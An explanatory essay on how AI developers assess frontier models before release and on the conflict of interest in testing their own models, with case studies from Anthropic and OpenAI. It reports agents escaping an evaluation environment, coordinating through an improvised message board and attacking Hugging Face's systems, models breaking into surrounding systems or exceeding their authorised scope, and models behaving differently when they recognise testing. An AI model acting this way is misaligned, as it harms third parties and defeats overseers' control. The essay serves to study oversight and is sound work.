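# Risk assessment before AI models are released, and the conflict of interest when developers test their own models

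## How a developer assesses a model before release

In a pre-deployment risk assessment, the developer of an AI model identifies the model's dangers, tests for them and judges how serious they are before putting the model to use. The developer then decides whether to release the model, release it with restrictions, keep it for use inside the company or hold it back. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all assess their most capable models in this way. Kumari notes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much of the testing stays inside the companies.

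The company that judges a model's danger also profits from its release. Some people think the developer is still the best judge, because it knows the model and has full access to it. Others want the work done by independent assessors, or by bodies that answer to the state or to insurers. Sceptics doubt that any test before release can justify how much companies and governments rely on it.

### Basic terms

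A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier as long as its performance on a broad set of benchmarks (standard tests of ability) is no more than a year behind the best. A model therefore drops out of the category as newer ones overtake it.

Before releasing a model to customers and the public, a developer may put it to work inside the company, for instance on writing software. This is called internal deployment, and an assessment just before release comes too late to address its dangers. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic describes a separate review before internal deployment. It also argues that some kinds of misalignment (a model acting in ways its developer did not intend) are more likely to cause catastrophic harm through use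 inside the company than outside it.

Developers assess models under a safety framework, a published policy on which dangers the company tests for, what it will do about them and who decides. The framework sets thresholds, levels of capability or risk at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or hold the model back. To find out whether a model has reached a threshold, testers run capability evaluations, which check whether it can do something dangerous, such as help to make a biological weapon. These evaluations are informative only if the testers put enough work into elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or further training to bring out the model's full ability. Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk from a model, such as refusals, filters, monitoring and limited access. Residual risk is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. The developer reports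 its tests and findings in a system card, which it publishes with the model and which can run to more than 200 pages.

Assessments also differ in who carries them out. The developer tests its own model in a first-party assessment, a contractor of the developer tests it in a second-party assessment, and an independent body tests it in a third-party assessment. People use the term "third-party" loosely. For example, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, also applies it to specialists whom a developer brings in to extend its own capacity, though many of them are second-party assessors under the stricter definition.

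Even an evaluator that the developer doesn't pay may work on the developer's terms. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before release under an unpaid agreement, with ten business days of access to the model. METR drafted the summary of its findings, Anthropic could then review and edit it, and METR approved the final version.

### Where the practice came from

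Much of the current practice took shape around GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Before the release, OpenAI engaged more than 50 outside experts in fields including cybersecurity, biological risk and international security to look for dangerous behaviour, and it described the work in a system card. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself without human help. The Center had access only to early versions, not the one OpenAI released, and could not train the model further.

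Two months later Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) published *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*, a survey of expert opinion on what the leading AI companies should do. They sent it to 92 people from the companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. Of those, 98% somewhat or strongly agreed that the companies should carry out pre-deployment risk assessments. However, the researchers had chosen whom to survey, and the one-line statement did not specify a method. The same share backed third-party audits of models, so respondents evidently wanted outside assessments as well as the developer's own.

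By then companies had begun to write the practice into policy. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before deploying them, to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards could not keep its risk below the threshold. The commitments were voluntary. They called for input from trusted outsiders, including governments where appropriate, but each company still set its own thresholds and judged whether its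 models had crossed them.

### Conflict of interest and dishonesty

A person or organisation has a conflict of interest when they stand to gain from one outcome of a judgement they are making. The term describes their position, not how they behave. A surgeon who is paid for each operation has a conflict of interest when advising a patient whether to have surgery, even if the advice is sound and the surgeon believes it.

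An assessor who neither lies nor hides anything can still be swayed, because most of the evidence about a new model can be interpreted in more than one way. For example, a team may recheck a worrying result, find a flaw in the test and discount the result, but accept a reassuring result from an equally flawed test without rechecking it.

Brundage and colleagues distinguish two weaknesses of internal assessment. The first is that developers have a limited ability to anticipate what their systems will do in the world. The second is that developers decide when their own systems are too risky to release while also pursuing capability, speed and market position, which they call a structural conflict of interest. They describe pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of a review or sign it off early to meet a launch date. They also point to research on groupthink, the tendency of people in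 close-knit teams to keep doubts to themselves and explain warnings away together. All of this can happen without anyone lying, so checking whether a developer's statements are true would not be enough to detect it. Someone with no stake in the outcome would also have to review the developer's judgements.

Every stage of an assessment involves at least one choice that test results cannot settle, so a bias towards release could enter at any stage. Evidence is needed to establish how far developers' judgements actually favour release.

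### The steps and the judgement in each

The Frontier Model Forum describes two stages of assessment. The developer first assesses the model's capabilities. If they cross a threshold, the developer applies safeguards, evaluates them and judges whether the residual risk is acceptable. In practice, the two stages consist of eight steps.

A developer first chooses which threats to test for, since nobody can test for everything. Safety frameworks concentrate on severe harms, typically chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research or escapes its developer's control. For each danger, the developer needs a threat model, which describes who would do the harm, what skills they already have and what stands in their way. Brundage and colleagues think that auditors should also cover the theft of models and data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. The developer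 has to judge which harms are serious enough to include and what kind of attacker to assume. If it leaves out a danger, the omission is hard to spot later because no test will produce a worrying result.

The developer then tests the model. The tests include automated question sets, longer tasks that the model carries out with software tools, trials with human participants, and red teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of the model. The most important requirement is that a test measures the danger itself and not something that resembles it. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a test of knowledge about pathogens, which may measure the ability to make a weapon or may only reflect general microbiology. Difficulty also matters, because a test that is too easy cannot show when a model is approaching the threshold, and one that is too hard misses dangerous abilities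 the model already has.

Someone must also grade the answers, and developers increasingly use another AI model for this. Kumari reports that Anthropic itself warns that these automated judges may overlook harmful information and favour longer answers and models from the same company. On its Transparency Hub, a site where it summarises its system cards, Anthropic (2026) describes a hacking test called ExploitGym, in which the model taking the test was also used to grade whether the break-in had exploited the intended flaw.

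A low score may mean that the model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to bring it out, so elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's abilities, is a separate step. Testers commonly use a "helpful-only" version of the model, one without safeguards, so that refusals do not hide what it can do. They can also give the model tools, more time and more attempts, or train it on the task. There is no natural stopping point, because another week of work might raise the score. A company that prefers a low score can therefore decide that it has done enough, without falsifying anything. Models can also recognize that they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness and may change how they behave. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its August risk assessment that this awareness may be more common than it believes.

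The developer then compares the results with the threshold, which is sometimes a number. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55.8% on an internal test that Anthropic built from engineering problems its staff had solved. This is well below the 85% that, by Anthropic's own estimate, a model able to substitute for its research staff would score. Other thresholds are described only in words.

A result that crosses a threshold does not settle the matter either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two earlier models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, covers a test of how well a model can plan and run a covert influence campaign. A helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated (too easy to tell strong models apart) and used simulated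 people as its targets. Both objections are reasonable, but they would presumably have applied equally to a low score, and a reader of any assessment can ask whether the company would have raised them in that case. A developer can also change its thresholds. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* contains updated thresholds for both the automation of AI research and novel biological and chemical weapons.

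If the model needs safeguards, the developer has to test whether they work. A safeguard can fail by letting a dangerous request through or by blocking a legitimate one, and reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (SecureBio, 2026) describes a test that measures both. The test, BioTIER, has 542 prompts written by experts with doctoral-level knowledge and divided into three tiers. The first covers the narrow set of topics with the highest risk, which SecureBio thinks developers should restrict. The second covers risky topics that verified researchers should be able to reach, and the third covers ordinary biology that should be open to everyone. SecureBio records how many hazardous prompts a model refuses and how many benign ones it answers.

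Tests that use single prompts can miss failures because a user can approach a forbidden subject gradually. Kumari reports that Anthropic therefore recommends simulated conversations and fails a model that gives an inappropriate answer at any point in one. Deciding how many refusals of honest biologists are acceptable to block one attacker is a value judgment, and the developer has a commercial reason to avoid annoying customers.

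Residual risk is the hardest part of the assessment to measure. It depends on how many people would attempt the harm, how much the model would help them, how often the safeguards would fail and how bad the outcome would be. For catastrophes, there is hardly any record from which to estimate these factors. Developers mostly express residual risk in words. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from chemical and biological weapons "low but not negligible" with safeguards in place. In August 2026, it raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity tests made the company less certain.

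Some developers present their reasoning as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to the Frontier Model Forum, reviewers look for mistakes such as treating a lack of evidence for a danger as evidence that there is none, and dismissing contrary data. The Forum also says that acceptable risk depends on the deployment context and "the broader risk landscape". The second phrase allows a company to argue that similar models are already available elsewhere.

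The company then decides whether to release the model, to whom, and with what safeguards. Companies differ in who makes the final decision. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable to everyone, with extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and limited Mythos, which has looser ones, to vetted individuals and organisations. The people deciding must weigh a risk that falls largely on the public against benefits that go partly to the company, usually with a launch date in mind.

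The developer publishes its results last and chooses what to include. Some omissions protect the public, since a detailed account of how a model could help someone build a weapon would itself be dangerous. But Brundage and colleagues point out that outsiders with only the public documents can seldom determine the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a negative finding.

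### The chemical and biological assessment of Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 as its most capable model for general use. In its *System Card* (2026) for the model, Anthropic assesses it against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns known weapons. According to the card for Mythos 5.1, a model reaches this threshold if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to synthesise one. CB-2 concerns novel weapons, and a model reaches it if it can functionally replace rare expert talent, which Anthropic judges to be the limiting factor in developing such weapons. If the limiting factor is something else, such as laboratory skill or access to materials, tests of scientific expertise would overstate the danger.

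Anthropic ran automated tests on the model and also had experts red-team it. It tested the underlying model, without the additional safeguards of its products. Throughout, it compared the model with Mythos 5.1, which it had assessed three weeks earlier. The evidence for Mythos 5.1 included evaluations that people ran, automated tests for CB-1, and two automated tests for CB-2. One of the CB-2 tests measured how well the model could predict the properties of RNA sequences and design new ones. The other measured how well it could predict whether altered versions of the protein shell of AAV, a small virus that gene therapists use to carry DNA into cells, would still package their contents. Anthropic reserves tests with human experts and participants for models near the frontier. It relied on automated tests alone for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, which followed in October.

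Anthropic decided how the weaknesses that the experts found bore on the threshold. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) names two outside evaluators that tested the model before release, METR and Frontier Design. METR's work concerned AI research and development, and METR says it did not set out to verify whether the model complied with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies.

Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as reaching the CB-1 threshold because it found the model broadly as capable as earlier ones it had treated that way. In its summary for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concedes that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether any model gives significant help in making known weapons. Given that doubt, it chose caution and accepted safeguards that its evidence did not strictly prove necessary. An interest in release would have favored the opposite decision, and this part of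 the assessment shows no sign of it.

Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 fell below the CB-2 threshold. The model performed about as well as Mythos 5.1 across the tests, and according to Anthropic the red-teaming experts found that it had not improved on the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. It struggled to produce new ideas. It sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature because it had relied on the abstracts of papers. It also made scientific errors that users without expertise in the area failed to notice. This last weakness bears directly on Anthropic's definition of the threshold, because the model has not replaced an expert if the user still needs one to catch its mistakes.

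The argument is coherent, but much of it depends on Anthropic's judgment. No score separates a model that can replace rare talent from one that cannot. Anthropic decided which weaknesses were disqualifying, and it would also have to decide how much improvement was enough to remove them. The definition can also be challenged, because a model that cannot replace an expert might still make one much faster, and a threshold based on replacement may miss that case.

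Anthropic also relies on comparisons between models. It held its judgement on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". Opus 5.5 then passed largely because it resembled Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic later placed two smaller models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, below CB-2 because they were weaker than models it had already cleared. This saves time when releases are weeks apart, but a mistake about the first model would carry over to the later ones.

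Because Anthropic classed Opus 5.5 as CB-1, it deployed the model with the protections it calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). These include classifiers, automated filters that work in real time to stop the model from giving harmful help. Although Anthropic had placed the model below CB-2, it also added the expanded biology safeguards first used on Claude Fable 5, which restrict access to dual-use research, meaning work that could be used for harm as well as good. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that organisations whose biological research is affected by the restrictions can apply to Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program. Sonnet 5.5 also counts as CB-1 and scored close to Opus 5.5 on three automated tests for that threshold, but Anthropic released it without the expanded safeguards because it judged the model much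 weaker at the work that novel weapons would require. Anthropic's judgement therefore also determines which models below CB-2 get the expanded safeguards.

Anthropic was still adjusting the strictness of its filters around the time of the release. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported in August that the company had cut the number of biology requests it blocked on Fable 5 by about 85%, while still barring dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. The company wanted to reduce false positives, which are legitimate requests blocked by mistake. That may well have been the right correction, since a filter that stops most ordinary biology harms medicine. The change also made the product more useful to paying customers, and outsiders cannot easily separate the benefit to science from the benefit to the company.

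Such changes can continue after the system card is published. SecureBio ran BioTIER repeatedly on models from ten developers between 6 October and 5 November 2026. Most results stayed flat, but in early November one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of benign biology prompts to about 57%.

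## The case for developers assessing their own models

The case for letting developers test their own models is mostly practical. They have the model, the people who built it and the computers to run it on, and they can change it when a test goes badly. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI accepts that outside assessors add protection against "self-confirmation", but it treats their work as a supplement and keeps the main assessment and the final decision for itself.

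### What developers can do that outsiders cannot

Some tests are too large for most outsiders to run. OpenAI gives the example of gpt-oss, its open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. To find out whether an attacker could train the models to become dangerous in biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI did that training itself and tested the result. It had outside assessors spend several weeks reviewing its methods and results rather than repeating the experiments, because the work took infrastructure and expertise "not commonly available outside of major AI labs". OpenAI changed the final training process in response and published its reasons for declining some of the assessors' recommendations.

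This is good evidence that a developer sometimes has to run the experiment, but weaker evidence that the developer should also interpret the results, since the reviewers found gaps that mattered to the decision. Access is a weaker argument than computing power for developers assessing their own models, because a developer can grant access to anyone it chooses.

Developers can also test new versions faster than outside teams can. OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), combines occasional deeper studies with automated tests that can keep up with frequent releases. An outside team usually has the model for a fixed period, as METR did with Claude Opus 5.5, and may have to start again when the next version arrives.

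Other dangers arise before a model is ready for release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a closed environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers.

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's response. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token (the small piece of text a model produces in one step) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the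 activity it covers. The developer has to run such a system, though an outsider could check whether it works.

The developer can also fix what it finds. After the attack, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the hacking test its agents had been taking, and added tempting targets to see whether a model would break into the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, went for those targets in 56% of the tests when OpenAI ran it without its usual safeguards. The newer GPT-6 Astra never did, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI published this result about six weeks after disclosing its agents' part in the attack, and it is hard to see how an outside body could have built a test and had a model ready to pass it in that time. However, OpenAI itself chose which behaviour to train against, designed the test and graded the result. Astra's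 score could mean that it learned to respect limits in general, or only in situations that resemble the incident.

A developer that expects lawsuits and bad publicity also has a reason to test its models honestly. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

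That reason is weakest for the most serious dangers. OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Few companies could pay for damage on that scale, and most of the loss would fall on people with no say in the release. The California suit also came four months after the attack. A developer can still reply that each outsider given deep access adds to the risk of a leak.

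### Who makes the decision

OpenAI's framework, dated 15 April 2025, tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

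OpenAI's staff develop and run the evaluations. The Safety Advisory Group, leaders from different parts of the company, approves the threat models, determines whether a model has crossed a threshold and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendations. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, but everyone who judges the model before that stage works for the company that wants to release it.

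In October 2025, OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, and the committee became part of the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocates who opposed the outcome, details the conditions on which the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the restructuring. The committee may require further safeguards or stop a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the nonprofit's board but may observe meetings of the company's board. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not the financial interests of shareholders. On paper, then, someone with no duty to OpenAI's investors can refuse a release that management wants.

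OpenAI has changed its practice since the summer of 2026 but does not appear to have replaced the framework. On 18 August it promised to "evolve" the document. On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It was still working on a framework to codify this. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists no new version among its posts from 7 October to 9 November.

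OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that by 18 November a model had to pass one safety review before moving from research to employee use and another before release. It adds that the advisory group "may" review OpenAI's determinations and that the board committee may oversee them. This wording is looser than that of the 2025 framework, which gives both bodies a standing role.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how it meets Californian and European law. OpenAI (2026) describes the older framework as "the foundation" of its approach. The newer one applies to models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally. Not For Private Gain points out that California can penalise OpenAI for violating the newer document, which omits the promise to stop development at the Critical threshold.

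Anthropic and Google DeepMind divide the work differently. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, a comparison on the forum LessWrong, covers the policies both companies had in 2025. Anthropic sent high-risk cases to its board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees it created to protect its public mission. It also wrote separate reports on a model's capabilities and its safeguards, a practice OpenAI then adopted. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy and now sets out much of its reasoning in public documents such as the August *Risk Report*.

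Google DeepMind's policy required a response plan for any model that reached an alert threshold, and corporate councils had to review and approve the plan. The policy listed three internal councils as examples (DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council), which left the company free to choose another. METR compared three developers' policies for an early edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that all three developers said they intended to explore oversight by boards or outside parties. OpenAI's committee goes well beyond an intention because it has the power to stop a release, but its value depends on whether it learns enough, early enough, to use that power.

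### Releases that developers limited or held back

Developers can point to cases in which their own tests worked to their disadvantage. OpenAI has documented one such case, involving GPT-6 Astra, in some detail. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It had concluded this the night before, based on internal evaluations from the previous few days and expert assessments.

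In further testing, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During this test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it also built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a file. On 1 September, OpenAI classed Astra as its first model to reach the Critical threshold.

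OpenAI released the model two days later, with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger protections. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At first, only a small group of testers could use its advanced cyber abilities, with wider access for defenders to follow. OpenAI acknowledged that this restriction would also stop some agencies and businesses from doing legitimate work on their own security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The restriction was partly temporary, since OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a product for cybersecurity work, on 5 November.

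The classification counts in OpenAI's favour. The first result was ambiguous, and a company looking for a reason to release could have said that the evidence fell short of Critical. Outside pressure may still explain part of what followed. OpenAI had disclosed its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack less than three weeks before the August announcement, and any company in that position would have found it difficult to release a powerful hacking model without visible restrictions. OpenAI gives both the attack and Astra's test results as reasons for slowing its training, including a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release.

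OpenAI went further with the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to a *Wall Street Journal* story that Reuters relayed in September 2026, the company shelved a release planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November OpenAI confirmed that it was holding the model back and cited it as a case where the company needed more time to meet its safety standards. The hold did not extend to GPT-6.1 Terra, for which OpenAI published a safety document on 26 October.

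OpenAI was under pressure here too. It had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it called a competitive cost, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. The pause came during a series of security incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. Developers also have a commercial reason to hold back a model that exceeds its instructions, because customers would not want it working on their systems. The decision is therefore weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do if a model served its customers well and endangered only other people.

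Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, as it later did with Mythos 5.1. Restricting access costs a developer less than cancelling a release, because customers who pass the vetting can still pay. It also leaves the developer to decide who counts as trustworthy.

In September 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attributed the delay of a Muse model to safety and security concerns. Executives at rival companies were calling for slower development across the industry at the time. A company can answer such calls by saying it already delays unsafe models, so his statement is weak evidence about what Meta's tests had found.

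Anthropic's decision to delay training new advanced models for six weeks may be a clearer example. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic said it made the decision independently of any security incidents. If so, a developer slowed down without being forced to by a public failure, but the only evidence of its motive is its own statement.

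### How well the internal checks work

The Hugging Face attack casts doubt on the claim that developers know their models best. Not For Private Gain compiled a timeline from OpenAI's disclosures and press reports. A team at OpenAI noticed as early as May that agents working on separate tasks were communicating through an improvised message board, but did not understand what this meant. On 27 June, staff connected suspicious activity to the cyber evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed cyber evaluations three days later.

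About 700 agents then took part in the attack. OpenAI took a week to realise that the agents were its own, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the attack public. OpenAI had not been running the monitors that read a model's reasoning on these evaluations. It had access to everything that happened, and more warning than any outside assessor would have had, but it lacked people who recognised the danger and had the authority to stop the work. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring, which may help staff recognise such dangers, but it is less clear that this gives them the authority to act.

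Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused some of Astra's training but continued smaller-scale work. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August and released the model the following week, without updating the framework. Not For Private Gain argues that the company was improvising its safeguards when it needed them.

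OpenAI described those safeguards publicly and judged that they sufficiently minimised the risk. Whether this satisfies the rule depends on whether a company may write the standard after seeing the model it applies to. If it may, the rule provides little protection, because the company can set the standard at whatever level of safety it has already achieved.

The nonprofit's committee is supposed to guard against this. In May 2026 Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had formally requested delays to models twice. He said it had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had resisted. This is the strongest evidence that an internal check at OpenAI can delay a release. But the public does not know when or why the committee used this power, so outsiders cannot tell whether it dealt with serious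 dangers or missing paperwork.

Critics doubt that the committee can do more. Its members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. As of September, everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Two directors who had recently joined both boards run businesses that are significant OpenAI customers. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". It is unknown whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes before the Hugging Face attack.

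The campaign graded OpenAI on 20 of the commitments it made to the attorneys general. It rated the company compliant on five and presumed it compliant on eight more because the public record did not let the campaigners check. It found possible noncompliance with three: the duty to consider only the mission in safety decisions, the duty to give the nonprofit enough staff and resources, and the requirement for a majority of independent directors. The other four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due. These grades come from critics of the restructuring, and they measure how OpenAI governs itself more than how good its safety framework is.

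Internal checks also depend on the staff who carry them out, and a company can reorganise its staff without changing its framework. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that in July, the month of the attack, OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Outsiders can read which body should review a model, but they cannot reliably learn how many people do the work.

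OpenAI's own proposals now go beyond self-assessment. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, calls for stronger public institutions to carry out evaluations before release and support independent assessments. In a later post, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the company had chosen the September pause without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. They want common standards so that a company that takes more precautions does not fall behind one that takes fewer. This is a serious concession, because it means that even a developer with sound judgement may lose ground to competitors if it acts on what its tests show.

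Common standards would also need measurements that companies can compare. OpenAI proposes to base them partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and has published its models' progress on this measure. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom adds that OpenAI calculates the figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

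## The case for independent assessors, and what they have found

Readers cannot check OpenAI's perplexity figures or most of the other claims developers publish about their models. Supporters of independent assessment want someone outside the company to see and judge the evidence behind those claims.

Part of the case for independent assessors is that they are less prone to bias, or what OpenAI calls self-confirmation. An outsider has no earlier conclusion to defend and is more likely to ask whether the test behind a reassuring result was any good.

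Outsiders may also know things that the developer's staff do not. AI companies employ many machine-learning researchers but few people who have had to show that a railway signal or a reactor's control system is safe. The rail and nuclear industries have had decades to learn how safety arguments go wrong.

Brundage and colleagues also point out that developers have good reasons to keep many details confidential, and that interpreting them takes expertise. Publishing more would therefore help outsiders only up to a point. Investors have the same difficulty with a company's accounts, so they rely on an auditor who has seen the books. An auditor of an AI developer would likewise read confidential material and publish a conclusion for others to use. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in demand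 for such work.

An auditor's conclusion is worth more than the company's only if the auditor saw enough to reach it independently. Outside assessments differ greatly in how much the auditor sees.

### Four kinds of outside work

In the simplest kind of independent assessment, the assessor sends a model prompts or tasks through an interface, much as a customer would. The developer may switch off some safeguards or provide an unreleased version. Such tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability or behaves badly. But a clean result may only mean that the testers failed to elicit a problem that exists, especially since they usually know little about how the developer trained the model.

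Other assessors review a developer's written safety case. They look for undefined terms, missing steps and evidence that does not support the claim it is cited for. They do not need access to the model, and they can find errors of reasoning that no test would expose. But the developer chose the evidence, and a reviewer who has only the document cannot tell what else the developer knew.

An audit of practices examines the company as well as its models. Auditors check whether the company follows its own policies, whether its security controls exist, and who can stop a dangerous activity. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover computing hardware and governance too, since a model can cause harm without leaving the company. Such an auditor might have asked OpenAI why it was not running its reasoning monitors on the cyber evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack.

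Assessors can also work inside the company, where they can follow a question from one document or person to the next. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessors. The METR employees may publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

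### Levels of assurance

An audit can range from a few days of prompting to months inside a company, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The levels describe how much an auditor has to take on trust, not how safe the model is. Two audits could therefore both conclude that a risk is low and still deserve very different levels of confidence.

AAL-1 matches current best practice. The auditor depends heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the whole organisation.

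An auditor at AAL-3 would take even less for granted, and one at AAL-4 could rule out deception by the company about anything important. Neither level is achievable yet, for technical and organisational reasons, and the paper calls for research and pilot projects to make both possible. For now, even a good auditor has to assume some honesty on the company's part.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the conditions under which a finding holds, and to treat it as expired when those conditions change. A new filter, a new tool or more training can make an accurate conclusion misleading within days. They propose combining occasional in-depth studies of things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, with automated monitoring of things that change quickly and a new review after any serious incident.

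### What outsiders found before November 2026

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of testing each other's models. Each company ran its own internal tests through the other's developer interface, with some safeguards relaxed. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models on most of its tests, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's own models answered more questions and made more mistakes.

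A competitor also has a conflict of interest, since it may gain from bad news about its rival. That makes Anthropic's favourable result for OpenAI's o3 more believable. However, both companies tested models that were already on sale, so the exercise could not influence the decision to release them. OpenAI had also released GPT-5 by the time the results appeared, and said the new model did better on several of the weaknesses.

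Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes six outside reviewers' assessment of that argument, which involved no testing. Each reviewer spent about one day a week on it for three months. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and had the chance to comment on a draft, but otherwise the reviewers worked from published documents.

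DeepMind argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both situational awareness (an understanding of its own circumstances) and the ability to act undetected as well as the most skilled humans can. Its tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both. If both abilities are necessary, a model that lacks either one is safe in this respect, however strong it is in the other.

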